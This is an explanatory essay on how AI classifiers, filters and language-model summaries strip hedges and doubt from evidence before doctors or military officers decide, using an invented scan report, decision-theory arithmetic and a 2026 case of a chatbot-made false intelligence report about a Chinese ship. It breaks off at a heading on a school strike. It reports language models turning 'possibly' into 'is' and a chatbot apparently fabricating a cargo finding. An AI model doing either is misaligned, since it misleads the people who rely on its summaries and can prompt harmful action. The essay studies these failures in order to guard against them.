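# When AI preprocessing of evidence hides uncertainty from human decision makers

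## How evidence passes through AI before a person decides

AI preprocessing of evidence means using software to sort, merge or shorten evidence before a person sees it and acts on it. Hospitals use it to rank scans and condense patient records. Armed forces use it to merge radar, camera and other readings into one picture of their surroundings, a process engineers call sensor fusion. Intelligence agencies use it to search and summarize more reports than their analysts could read. A person still makes the decision, but bases it on the processed version rather than the raw evidence.

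An evidence chain is the sequence of steps, by machines and people, from raw evidence to the person who decides. A handover is a point in the chain where one step passes its output to the next. Most AI steps in the chain filter, combine or summarise. Filtering keeps some items and moves the rest to a discard pile that the decision maker never sees. Combining merges several items into one estimate, score or picture. Summarising replaces a long text with a shorter one that should keep its meaning.

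People hand these jobs to software because there is more evidence than anyone has time to read. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) traces this worry to a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, who wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Organisations had ways of reducing the load long before AI. Huber (1982), in *Organizational Information Systems*, described how routing a message to a few departments spares the others from handling it, and how summarising gives those who receive it less to read. Huber distinguished both from message modification, in which the mental limits or motives of the sender or receiver distort the meaning. But a single rewrite can both shorten a message and modify it, and a person who receives only the short version can't tell whether the meaning has changed.

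People filter evidence without AI tools, too. A doctor with three hundred unread reports reads whichever ones happen to be on top of the pile.

### One scan report on its way to a doctor

A hypothetical 61-year-old former smoker has a chest CT scan because of a persistent cough. The radiologist finds a nodule, a small round spot in the lung, and writes a hedged report. A classifier (a program that assigns items to categories) combines the report's text with the patient's age and smoking history and returns a score between 0 and 1 for "needs cancer follow-up". A filter puts every patient who scores above 0.50 on a worklist. A language model then condenses each listed patient's file into a line or two for the clinic, where a doctor has to get through twenty such patients before lunch.

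| Handover | What passes | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist to classifier | "8 mm nodule, right upper lobe. Possibly inflammatory; cannot exclude early malignancy. Breathing motion limits assessment. Suggest repeat CT in 3 months." | The images, and anything the radiologist thought but did not write down |
| Classifier to filter | 0.62 | The inflammation, the blurred image, the advice to scan again |
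| Filter to language model | The label "Suspected lung cancer", with the patient's file | The score, and how near it was to the cut-off |
| Language model to doctor | "CT: 8 mm right upper lobe nodule suspicious for malignancy. On suspected cancer list." | "Possibly inflammatory", the blurred image, the advice to scan again |

No step in this chain was wrong. The nodule is real, 0.62 is more than 0.50, and cancer was among the possibilities the radiologist raised. But the summary omits the explanation she listed first, her warning about the image, and her advice to wait three months and look again. The language model had the full report in the file and could have kept all of this. The doctor can probably open the report with a click or two, but nothing in the summary gives a reason to.

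The second sentence of the summary, "On suspected cancer list," is also misleading. It looks like a second opinion that agrees with the scan, but the classifier drew its score largely from the radiologist's report, so treating the two as independent counts much of the same evidence twice. The doctor gets no line at all about another patient, whose report scored 0.47 and was discarded.

The last handover closely resembles a real case. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, gave language models sentences from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-ray reports. One report described extra empty space behind the breastbone and listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease among the possible explanations. Asked only to paraphrase, the model Qwen3 (8B) dropped the hedge and attributed the space to the disease, which could lead a clinician to treat the disease too early.

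### What there is to be uncertain about

*Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (National Academies, 1994) defines uncertainty broadly, as a lack of precise knowledge of what the truth is. This definition covers several kinds of uncertainty, and a chain of AI processing steps can lose one kind while keeping another.

Source uncertainty is doubt already present in the evidence. In the hypothetical case, it comes from the patient's breathing, which blurred the image, and from the radiologist's inability to tell inflammation from early cancer. Processing uncertainty is doubt that the AI step adds. The classifier may have mishandled the phrase "cannot exclude", and the language model may have invented a detail.

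The score of 0.62 measures roughly how much this file resembles earlier files that staff marked for follow-up, though it is easily mistaken for a 62% chance of cancer. If a radiologist writes that she has no idea what a shadow is, her report probably deserves a follow-up score of 0.99. The classifier would then assign the report to follow-up with near certainty, but the finding would be as doubtful as before.

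When some of the uncertainty is expressed as a number, people also tend to overlook the rest. Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit's *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, a British guide for people who advise decision makers, recommends against presenting the quantified part alone when large uncertainties remain unquantified, because the result looks more precise than it is. In the scan example, 0.62 is the only figure for doubt in the chain, and nobody has worked out how much the blurring should count.

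Intelligence analysts also distinguish likelihood, which is how probable a judgment is, from analytic confidence, which is how good the evidence behind it is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times might give heads a 50% chance, and someone else might give the same chance to a coup in a country she has never studied. New evidence will hardly change the first estimate, but a single phone call could shift the second to 10% or 90%. Similarly, two patients might each have a 30% chance of cancer, one based on a sharp scan and the other on a blurred one. Another scan is likely to be more useful for the second patient, but a doctor who receives only "30%" cannot tell which patient this is.

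AI can also change a text's expressed certainty, which is how sure the text sounds about a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Belem and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences. In the first, experiments give "evidence to suggest that X may cause Y", and in the second, the experimenters conclude that X causes Y. The topic and direction of the claim stay the same, but the doubt disappears. They call such a change certainty distortion when it occurs in a rewrite meant to preserve meaning. In their tests, it affected up to 75% of a model's outputs, depending on the model and the task.

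Expressed certainty needs its own name because checking facts does not show when it is wrong. If the nodule does turn out to be cancer, anyone who grades the summary against the final diagnosis will mark "suspicious for malignancy" as a good call, and might even prefer it to the radiologist's careful wording. It was still a bad account of what anyone knew at the time. In *Uncertainties, intelligence, and risk management*, Pate-Cornell says that human advisers should not present the most likely hypothesis as if they were sure of it. The same rule fits the summary, which did slightly worse because the radiologist had put a different explanation first.

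### Calibration and resolution

Nobody can tell from one patient whether "30%" was the right number. Over many patients it becomes possible. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated things turn out true. Suppose a hospital has a tool that gives each of 100 patients with a nodule a chance of cancer, and a year later the hospital knows who had it (the figures are invented):

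| Stated chance of cancer | Patients | Patients who had cancer | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

This tool is perfectly calibrated. If 10 of the last 20 patients had had cancer instead of 16, the tool would have been overconfident about that group, stating an 80% chance of cancer when only 50% had it.

Calibration is not enough to make a tool useful. Thirty of the 100 patients had cancer, so a tool that gave every patient a 30% chance of cancer would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone decide whom to send for a biopsy. It would lack resolution, which is how well a report separates likelier cases from less likely ones.

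Suppose the good tool now has a filter that puts everyone at 30% or above on a list labeled "suspicious" and leaves out the percentages. Of the 50 patients on the list, 25 have cancer. A doctor who has learned from experience that "suspicious" means about even odds is well calibrated. But however much experience the doctor has with the label, they can't tell the patients at 30% from the patients at 80% without the original scores.

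If a language model then changes "suspicious for cancer" to "CT shows cancer", a doctor who believes the summary will be wrong about half the people on the list, so calibration is lost too. The two losses need different fixes. Telling doctors to trust the summaries less may bring their beliefs back to 50%, but it won't recover the difference between 30% and 80%.

### Uncertainty absorption, and what AI changes

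Little of this is new. Thirteen years before his essay on attention, Herbert Simon described the mechanism with the political scientist James March in *Organizations* (1958; second edition 1993). They called it uncertainty absorption, which happens when someone in an organisation draws inferences from a body of evidence and passes on the inferences instead of the evidence. The recipients are in a poor position to check the inferences and mostly have to trust the person who made them. That person gains a good deal of quiet influence, because everyone else treats their version as fact.

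The idea has lasted. Luhmann devoted a chapter to it in *Organization and Decision*, and Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues found in *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* that the book's concepts still resonate with scholars.

Absorption can happen even when everyone is honest. In *Information and Communication in Organizations*, Deimen and Szalay model two reasons why information gets worse on its way to a decision maker. The innocent one is that people who see information reduce it to what is relevant to themselves. A clerk who books scans needs "CT in 3 months" from the radiologist's report but has no use for the word "inflammatory". If the next person gets the clerk's note instead of the report, that person won't see the diagnosis. The same British toolkit warns analysts that however carefully they explain the uncertainty to their immediate client, only the central numbers may be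 passed further up, without the caveats.

Earlier studies of press releases, news and social media, which Belem and colleagues cite, suggest that people exaggerate around 30% of the scientific findings they pass on. A fair comparison therefore sets an AI chain against a human chain with its own faults, not against one that preserves every caveat.

One difference with AI is scale. A secretary who habitually leaves out "possibly" affects one clinic's letters, and colleagues may learn the habit and allow for it. A language model with the same tendency can affect every file it processes, in every hospital that has bought the product. The errors also run in the same direction, so they don't cancel out when someone combines many summaries.

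AI preprocessing also changes the wording of evidence. People's notes contain unintended clues about their quality, such as whether they were written carefully and at length or dashed off in three words. A language model puts solid and shaky findings into the same fluent prose, so readers can no longer use a note's roughness as a sign of doubt.

AI also makes it easy to run several automatic steps in a row. In the invented case, nobody looked at the file between the radiologist and the doctor. Before such automation, a nurse or junior doctor might have handled it in between and noticed that the label "Suspected lung cancer" was a bit strong for a report that began with inflammation. They might also have missed it. But each person who handles a file has a chance to catch an error, so automating these steps removes some of those chances while adding new places where errors can enter.

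The last difference is that there may be no author to question. A doctor who wonders about a colleague's note can call the colleague and ask how sure she was. Wendt (2021), in *Organized Futures*, argues on theoretical grounds that software in organisations hides its routines from users and leaves them less room to interpret or negotiate what something means. This is only modest support, because Wendt focuses more on forms, files and case-management systems than on language models and offers no measurements. A language model can answer questions, but if the doctor asks why "possibly inflammatory" disappeared, the model will generate a plausible reason that may not be what caused the omission. Software does have one advantage over the colleague, who may have forgotten the case. If the hospital has stored what went into each step and which version of the model it used, someone can compare input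 with output and find the handover where the phrase dropped out.

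## When losing uncertainty changes the decision

Losing uncertainty often does no harm. A doctor who would order another scan whether the chance of cancer was 20% or 80% doesn't need to know which it is to make that decision. The loss matters when the missing information would have changed the decision, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out when that happens.

Suppose software merges radar, satellite images and radio signals and flags some ships as smugglers, and a coast guard officer decides which of them to board. Using invented figures, boarding a smuggler gains 1, and letting any ship go counts as 0. Boarding an innocent ship loses 9, because it delays the cargo and annoys a foreign government. If p is the probability that a ship is smuggling, boarding it is worth p − 9(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is above 0.9. The officer's decision threshold, the probability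 above which acting is better than not acting, is therefore 0.9. In general, if acting correctly gains G and acting wrongly loses L, the threshold is L / (G + L).

Half of the flagged ships have a probability of 0.6 and half have 0.95. Boarding a 0.95 ship is worth 0.50 on average, and boarding a 0.6 ship is worth −3.00. An officer who sees the probabilities boards only the 0.95 ships and gains 0.25 per flagged ship.

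Now suppose the screen shows only the word "positive". An officer who has learned from experience that 77.5% of positives are smugglers boards none of the ships, because that is below the threshold, and gains 0. An officer who thinks "positive" means the ship is certainly smuggling boards every ship marked positive and loses 1.25 per ship.

Replacing the probabilities with a label therefore adds 0.25 to the expected loss per ship through lost resolution, even when the officer understands the label. If the officer takes the label as certain, lost calibration adds another 1.25. An officer who understands the label does no better than without the software, and one who takes it as certain does worse.

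Both prices depend on the stakes. The next table changes only the loss from boarding an innocent ship:

| Loss from a wrong boarding | Threshold | Value per ship, seeing the probabilities | "Positive" read as 77.5% | "Positive" read as certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0 | −1.25 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | −4.63 |

If a mistake carries a loss of 1, the officer should board every flagged ship, so even an overconfident reading of the label does no harm. If the loss is 24, the officer should board none of them, and the label does no harm to an officer who knows what it means. For such an officer, merging the two kinds of ship does harm only if the threshold lies between 0.6 and 0.95.

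Weather forecasters make the same comparison for users with different stakes. Someone who can pay C to avoid a loss of L should pay when the chance of bad weather is above C/L, so a road crew with cheap salt should act at a much lower probability than an organiser who would have to cancel a concert. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) compared its ensemble, a set of forecasts that together give probabilities, with its single high-resolution forecast. The ensemble was more valuable for decisions at every ratio of cost to loss. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression, because the single forecast is not a summary of the ensemble.

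### Scoring the two losses separately

Often nobody has written down the stakes, but it is still possible to measure lost resolution and lost calibration. The usual tool is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. In 1973 Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

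Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, group the cases by their stated probability p. Let w be a group's share of all cases, q the share of the group in which the event happened, and b the share of all cases in which it happened. Then:

- calibration error = Σ w(p − q)²
- resolution = Σ w(q − b)²
- uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Murphy called calibration error "reliability", a confusing name because a higher number is worse. The uncertainty term depends only on how common the event is, so no report can change it. Bröcker (2008) showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the same split works for questions with more than two answers and for every strictly proper score, meaning any score on which forecasters do best by stating what they believe.

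For the flagged ships, b is 0.775 and the uncertainty term is 0.174. The other figures are:

| What the officer works from | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Value per ship when a mistake costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probabilities | 0 | 0.031 | 0.144 | 0.25 |
| "Positive", read as 77.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.174 | 0 |
| "Positive", read as certain | 0.051 | 0 | 0.225 | −1.25 |

By the Brier score, losing calibration is less than twice as bad as losing resolution (0.051 against 0.031), but for the officer it is five times as bad. The score does not reflect that a mistake loses nine times as much as a success gains, so a small change in the score can accompany a large change in the results.

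Two systems can have the same calibration and resolution and still differ in value. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of novices learning to judge images of blood cells, gives an example. System A gives a sixth of the images a 0% chance of showing a cancerous cell, two thirds a 50% chance, and the last sixth a 100% chance. System B gives half the images a chance of about 21% and the other half about 79%. Both systems are perfectly calibrated and have a resolution of 1/12. For a doctor who intervenes above 25%, A is worth slightly more (0.292 against 0.269). For a doctor who intervenes above 50%, B is worth much more (0.144 against 0.083), because A puts two thirds of the images exactly at the threshold.

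### What processing cannot add

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one report is better than another for everybody, whatever their stakes. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents his result as three conditions, any one of which guarantees the other two. The first is that the worse report is a garbling of the better one, meaning that someone could produce it from the better one alone by dropping detail, merging categories or adding random noise. The second is that a person with the better report could follow any strategy available to someone with the worse one. The third is that every ideally rational decision maker does at least as well with the better report, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever they stand to lose.

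The label "positive" is a garbling of the probabilities, because the software makes it by treating 0.6 and 0.95 alike. Systems A and B are each better for some doctor, so neither is a garbling of the other, and neither is better overall.

The data-processing inequality expresses the same limit as an amount of information. Let X be the truth (smuggler or not), E the evidence, and S a summary that a program makes from E. Then

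I(X; S) ≤ I(X; E)

where I(X; S), the mutual information, is the average amount by which learning S reduces uncertainty about X. In decision terms, as *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) puts it, garbling cannot reduce the lowest expected loss that a decision maker can achieve. This holds for combining as well as summarising. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) applies it to groups of language models: however a program pools their answers, the result is a garbling of what the models knew between them.

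The inequality applies only to a program that works from E alone. If the program also looks the ship up in a port register, it has added evidence, and its summary may well be better than the original file. The inequality also compares what an ideal reader could get out of each version, and few people could get that much out of a 400-page file.

A summary that loses nothing relevant is called sufficient. In symbols, P(X | S) = P(X | E), where S is the summary and E is all the evidence, so someone who has the summary would not change their mind about X after reading the evidence. If someone tosses a bent coin 100 times, the number of heads is sufficient for estimating how bent it is, and the order of the tosses adds nothing. But the order matters if the question is whether somebody swapped the coin halfway through. A summary can therefore be sufficient for one question but not another, and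 the person who writes it may not know what the reader will ask.

Bröcker applies the idea to forecasts. One forecast is sufficient for another if someone with only the first could imitate the second by adding randomness. The first forecast then has at least as much resolution as the second.

For a yes-or-no truth, a correctly calculated P(X | E) is sufficient. An officer who makes one kind of decision, with fixed stakes and no other information, needs only that probability. Even a light that comes on when the probability is above 0.9 would earn her the full 0.25 per ship. So compressing a whole file into one light can be harmless, but only under conditions that real decisions often don't meet.

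### Where one number runs out

The light is no longer a reliable guide once the stakes change. If the officer's government decides to count a wrong boarding as a loss of only 1, she should board the 0.6 ships too, but the light stays off for them. If she had the probabilities, she could apply the new threshold.

Even a probability is not enough if the harm from a mistake depends on what the ship turns out to be. Suppose a ship has a 95% chance of being a smuggler, and boarding a smuggler gains 1. If the other 5% is the chance of a fishing boat, and boarding one loses 1, then boarding is worth 0.90 on average. If it is instead the chance of a ship carrying foreign diplomats, and boarding one loses 50, then boarding is worth −1.55. The officer needs to know what the alternatives are as well as how likely they are. In the lung scan example from the last section, "possibly inflammatory" described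 such an alternative.

A probability may also not be enough for a reader who holds other evidence. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a simple example. One person knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Each correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%. They learn nothing if they exchange only these probabilities, but they can tell whether the connectors match once they exchange the names.

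Chu and Shen then tested language models on a richer version, in which one model was given an order and another the product's specifications. Combining the models' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications themselves gave it in all 60. The two Qwen models in the test gave exactly the right probabilities, so bad estimates did not cause the wrong answers for those two. In another task, three models were each given readings from a separate sensor on the same machine, and the sensors' errors were independent once the machine's true state was fixed. The models' probabilities were then enough to recover the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings, using a formula that counted the shared background information only once.

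The connector case matters because probabilities combine well when each source bears on the question separately, but badly when the pieces of evidence mean something only together. For example, knowing that a patient had pneumonia last month makes a large difference to how a doctor interprets "possibly inflammatory", but little difference if the doctor sees only "62%".

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves a more general negative result. If a person with her own information follows the sensible-looking rule of acting more readily as either her confidence or the program's rises, she can end up worse off than she could be, even when the program's confidence is perfectly calibrated. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

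### Waiting, and the weight of evidence

The officer may also be able to send a drone for a closer look before she decides. Suppose the drone always finds the truth and costs 0.5 per flight. If she sees the probabilities, she should board the 0.95 ships at once and send the drone to the 0.6 ships, which gives her an average of 0.30 per flagged ship. If she sees only "positive" and reads it as 77.5%, she should send the drone to every flagged ship, which gives her 0.275. The drone therefore makes up for most of what she loses by not seeing the probabilities. But it doesn't help an officer who thinks "positive" means certain, because she sees no reason to send it.

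Whether another look is worthwhile also depends on how much evidence is behind a probability, which is called the weight of evidence. Suppose the coast guard has found 7 smugglers among 10 ships inspected from one fleet, and 700 among 1,000 from another. The next ship from either fleet has about a 70% chance of being a smuggler. Statisticians can describe the two cases with the beta distributions Beta(7, 3) and Beta(700, 300). Beta(a, b) spreads belief over the possible values of an unknown rate. Here a and b act as counts of smugglers and innocent ships, and the average is a / (a + b).

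Now an inspector finds one more innocent ship in each fleet:

| | Before | After one innocent ship |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(7, 3) | 70% | 7/11 = 63.6% |
| Beta(700, 300) | 70% | 700/1,001 = 69.9% |

If the officer's threshold is 65%, she will stop boarding ships from the small-record fleet after one innocent ship, but she will stop boarding ships from the other fleet only after 77 innocent ships in a row.

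This difference doesn't matter if she has to decide about the next ship right now, because the probability is 70% for both fleets. It matters if she could first hear the result of one more inspection. Suppose a right boarding gains 35 and a wrong one loses 65, so boarding is worthwhile only above 65%. Boarding the next ship immediately then has an expected value of 5 in either fleet. Waiting for one more result raises this to about 5.4 for the fleet with 10 inspections, because she would decide not to board if the inspected ship were innocent. For the fleet with 1,000, it stays at 5, since no single result could change her decision. A summary that contains only "70%" hides which fleet is worth another inspection, and adding the three words "from 10 inspections" would give her that information.

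AI advice can also discourage people from looking further even when it is correct and they understand it perfectly. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a doctor who can run tests, which take effort, before deciding on a treatment. In the paper's example, 10% of patients have a severe condition that the treatment helps a lot, 30% have a mild one that it helps a little, and 60% have a condition that makes the treatment harmful. Without AI, the doctor runs some tests. With an AI tool that identifies the severe patients without error, she treats those patients, leaves everyone else untreated and stops testing, because testing the rest is no longer worth her effort. Mildly ill patients whom the tests would have found now go without treatment, and the quality of the final decisions falls by about 17.6%.

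The doctor in this model is acting sensibly, because she is better off with the tool once her effort is counted, but her patients are worse off. Chen and colleagues also prove that this can't happen when the doctor has only two possibilities to tell apart, under the kind of testing costs they assume. So a hospital that checks a tool on "cancer or no cancer" could miss a problem that appears once doctors use it to choose among several diagnoses.

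### The case for a plain answer

A doctor with twenty patients to see before lunch may think all of this is beside the point. She needs to know whom to call back, and a complete file doesn't help a patient if nobody opens it.

Blackwell's theorem doesn't answer this, because it assumes a reader who uses all the information perfectly and without effort. *Argus* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents on long tasks, calls a full record better "informationally, not computationally", since it may be too large or contradictory to use. Its solution is to keep the full record and also write a short version for the next decision. Hiding detail also helps in some economic models. In *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), someone whose only aim is to help a reader with limited attention may still hold back information so that the reader concentrates on the most important issues.

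An extra signal can't have negative value for an ideal reader, because she can ignore it. But real readers may treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own when the two overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that an informative signal can then make their decisions worse.

The best evidence for plain answers comes from an experiment in *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), in which 150 loan officers and other lending specialists approved or denied simplified versions of real loan applications. Some saw an AI risk score, and others saw only whether the score was above a cut-off. With the cut-off at 50%, the specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full score, and about 7% faster. This is probably because some people give the score too little weight. A specialist who hesitates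 over an applicant at 55% may approve one described only as above the cut-off, because that description also covers applicants at 90%.

This counts against always showing the number, but the experiment met the conditions under which a yes-or-no signal should be enough. Every correct approval or denial earned ten cents, so the right threshold was 50% for everyone. The applications contained nothing useful that the AI score had missed. Specialists did less well with cut-offs at 30% or 70%. A bank where a bad loan costs nine times what a good one earns would need a cut-off at 90%, and a loan officer who knows that the applicant has just lost his job would need more than a yes-or-no signal.

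Coarse wording has a measurable drawback when readers have different stakes. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events into the broad categories that foreign policy analysts commonly use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, including with categories recommended to US intelligence analysts. The study measured the information in the forecasts, but not whether a minister would have used it.

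Friedman and colleagues also describe a case where the reader clearly did need the number. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. In their report to President Kennedy, they described this as "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the phrase meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable.

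Reporting a probability can meet the objection that busy people need something short, since "60%" is shorter than "positive". People don't always use probabilities well, so a verdict may still be better for a routine decision. Someone then has to choose the cut-off, as hospitals do when they set alert thresholds, and that choice is also a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. If the company that sells the ship software sets its cut-off at 0.5, it has assumed that boarding an innocent ship does no more harm than catching a smuggler does good. The officer who has to answer for a wrong boarding might consider the harm nine times as great as the good, and she can't correct for the difference unless she knows the cut-off and can see the probability behind the flag.

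## Tracing the loss through a chain of reports: two US military cases from 2026

Even when we know that a missing doubt would have changed a decision, we have to check each handover in the chain of reports to find where it was lost. In 2026 journalists described two US military cases from the war with Iran that are worth examining this way. In one, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had made with a chatbot. In the other, a US strike hit a primary school.

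Two cases can't show how often such failures happen. These became public because one nearly ended in an armed boarding and the other killed more than 160 people. Errors that somebody quietly corrects, or that nobody notices, are rarely reported. But the two chains seem to have failed in nearly opposite ways, so a remedy for one could easily fail to fix the other.

### How to trace a loss

The procedure has four steps:

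1. List every handover between the raw evidence and the person who decided, including any that should have existed but didn't.
2. For each handover, write down what went in, what came out and what the step dropped.
3. For each dropped item, ask who could have seen it.
4. Mark what is unknown, and leave it marked.

The lung scan table in the first section covered the first two steps and was easy to fill in because the case was invented. In a real chain, people tend to list the systems on the official diagram and forget the informal handovers, such as an analyst pasting a paragraph into a chatbot. Each question to a chatbot and each answer that somebody copies out of it is a handover.

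The second step requires the actual texts, because the whole loss may come from one word. It also requires information that may never have been written down. In ordinary intelligence work, according to an article in The Cipher Brief, the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed "do not travel with the document". According to the article, analysts wrote short finished reports partly because they had no time to record everything else, and good AI tools could let them keep a searchable log of each step.

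The third step has three possible answers, each calling for a different fix. If the doubt was in the material the person was given and they overlooked it, the wording or layout may need to change. If it was in a file they could have opened but didn't, they needed a reason to open it. If they had no access to it, telling them to be more careful won't help.

The last step matters because a trace can also lose uncertainty as people pass it on. An investigator who writes "the chatbot probably gave no warning" in March may find in June that a colleague left out "probably" on a slide. It helps to note beside each entry whether it comes from an official finding, an unnamed source or the investigator's own inference.

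### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning to intercept the ship. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

The shipping journalist Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarized CNN's account, which drew on four unnamed people. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which runs US special forces, queried a chatbot using intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then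 used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and halted the operation.

| Handover | What went in | What came out | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence to chatbot | Intelligence related to the manifest, open-source information, signals intelligence | A finding that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons program | Which chatbot it was, what the analyst asked, what the manifest listed, whether the answer contained any doubt |
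| Finding to report | The chatbot's finding | A report in the standard format | Whether the wording became more certain, and how much the analyst edited |
| Report to the forces | The report | Aircraft in the air, a boarding party getting ready | Whether the report gave a likelihood, whether it mentioned AI, who approved it |
| Report back to the evidence | The report and the intelligence beneath it | The order to stop | Who looked, what made them look, how long it took |

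The table has no column for what each step dropped, because nobody outside the military can fill one in. The public accounts leave open whether the chatbot expressed any doubt, and the answer makes a large difference to what went wrong. Suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which both a uranium enrichment plant and a food factory might order. (This cargo is invented. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying.) The doubt could then have disappeared in at least three places:

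| Where the doubt disappeared | What the stored files would contain | A repair that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Between the answer and the report | An answer such as "possibly for enrichment", and a report without "possibly" | Compare the report with the answer before anyone circulates it |
| Inside the chatbot's answer | Evidence that fits several uses, and an answer that gives only one | Require a list of other cargoes that would fit the same evidence |
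| Nowhere, because no step ever expressed it | Evidence that doesn't point to weapons at all, and a finding the chatbot made up or misread | Have a person check the finding against the original documents |

Better handling of caveats would have been enough only if the report had lost a "possibly". If the chatbot made up the finding, there was no caveat to preserve. The missing doubt was processing uncertainty, the chance that the AI step itself had gone wrong, and someone would have had to add it from outside. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false", which best fits a made-up finding, though someone angry about a near miss might say the same of a report that merely overstated its evidence.

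If the command kept the analyst's questions, the chatbot's answers and the drafts, someone could settle the matter quickly. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's own principles require military AI to be traceable. But CNN also found that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces, so these records may not exist.

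The story's many retellings add little evidence for it. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) is a version by the news agency AFP that, like Schuler's, is based on CNN's reporting. All three accounts therefore come from one investigation with four sources, who may have learned some of the story from the same internal review. Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN.

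### Why the format mattered

The analyst also used AI to lay out the finding properly. Schuler reports that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, although reformatting sounds like the more harmless of the two uses of AI.

An officer who has read hundreds of reports in a standard format has learned that, before one arrives, somebody has usually weighed the sources and somebody else has usually read the draft. The layout is a fairly good sign of that work as long as it takes enough effort to produce that people who skip the work also tend to skip the layout. Once a chatbot can produce the layout in seconds, a checked report and an unchecked one look the same, and the officer's experience with the older reports becomes misleading.

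To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 95% of the traditional reports in this format are right, but only 60% of those that analysts make with a chatbot and don't check. If one report in ten is unchecked, 91.5% of all reports are right, and an officer would hardly notice the change. If half are unchecked, the figure falls to 77.5%. An officer who still trusts the format at 95% is badly overconfident, even though the tone of the reports hasn't changed. A line in each report stating how the analyst produced it would let the officer tell the two kinds apart, which would restore resolution in the sense used in the last section.

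Under US intelligence standards, analysts are already expected to state how likely a judgment is, but a likelihood that a chatbot supplied along with the rest of the layout may be no more reliable than the finding it describes. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute have studied the separate question of how officials react to such statements.

Essays in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, help explain why people accept such a report. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (June 2026) warned that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. Analysts who share their work can then pass on an illusion of understanding, because the text has the coherent explanations and confident language that readers associate with human reasoning. The essay describes what may happen, but the ship report fits that description closely.

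*AI and Expertise*, a September 2026 essay by a counterintelligence analyst who uses the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Officials can't watch a foreign government's meetings or an enemy's missiles themselves, so they reduce their uncertainty by delegating both their senses and their "sense-making" to an intelligence service. By this description, the analyst in the ship case delegated part of the job again, to a chatbot. The officers who received the report knew they were relying on an analyst, but whether they knew the analyst was relying on a chatbot is not public. If they didn't, they had no reason to ask how well the chatbot could read a manifest.

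### Did the check work?

The ship case could be read as a success. Officials looked at the evidence, found the error and stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship. Sending aircraft early may have been sensible, because the ship would have kept moving while officials reviewed the evidence. If the military always rechecks the underlying intelligence before it boards a foreign ship, the chain of reports had a working safeguard at the end.

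That defence depends on what prompted the closer look, which nobody has said publicly. A routine check would catch most errors of this kind, but if one officer happened to find the claim odd, the next false report might get through when that officer is on leave.

Even a routine check came late. In the last section, the officer who could send a drone for 0.5 was better off doing so whenever the probability was middling and a mistake would do serious harm. Rereading the evidence is much easier and safer than flying aircraft toward a Chinese ship. One of CNN's sources thought the episode "almost started a war", so the probability needed to justify boarding must have been very high, and even a small stated doubt would have been a good reason to reread the evidence first. A report with no visible doubt gave the officers less reason to do that before sending aircraft.

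### The school in Minab

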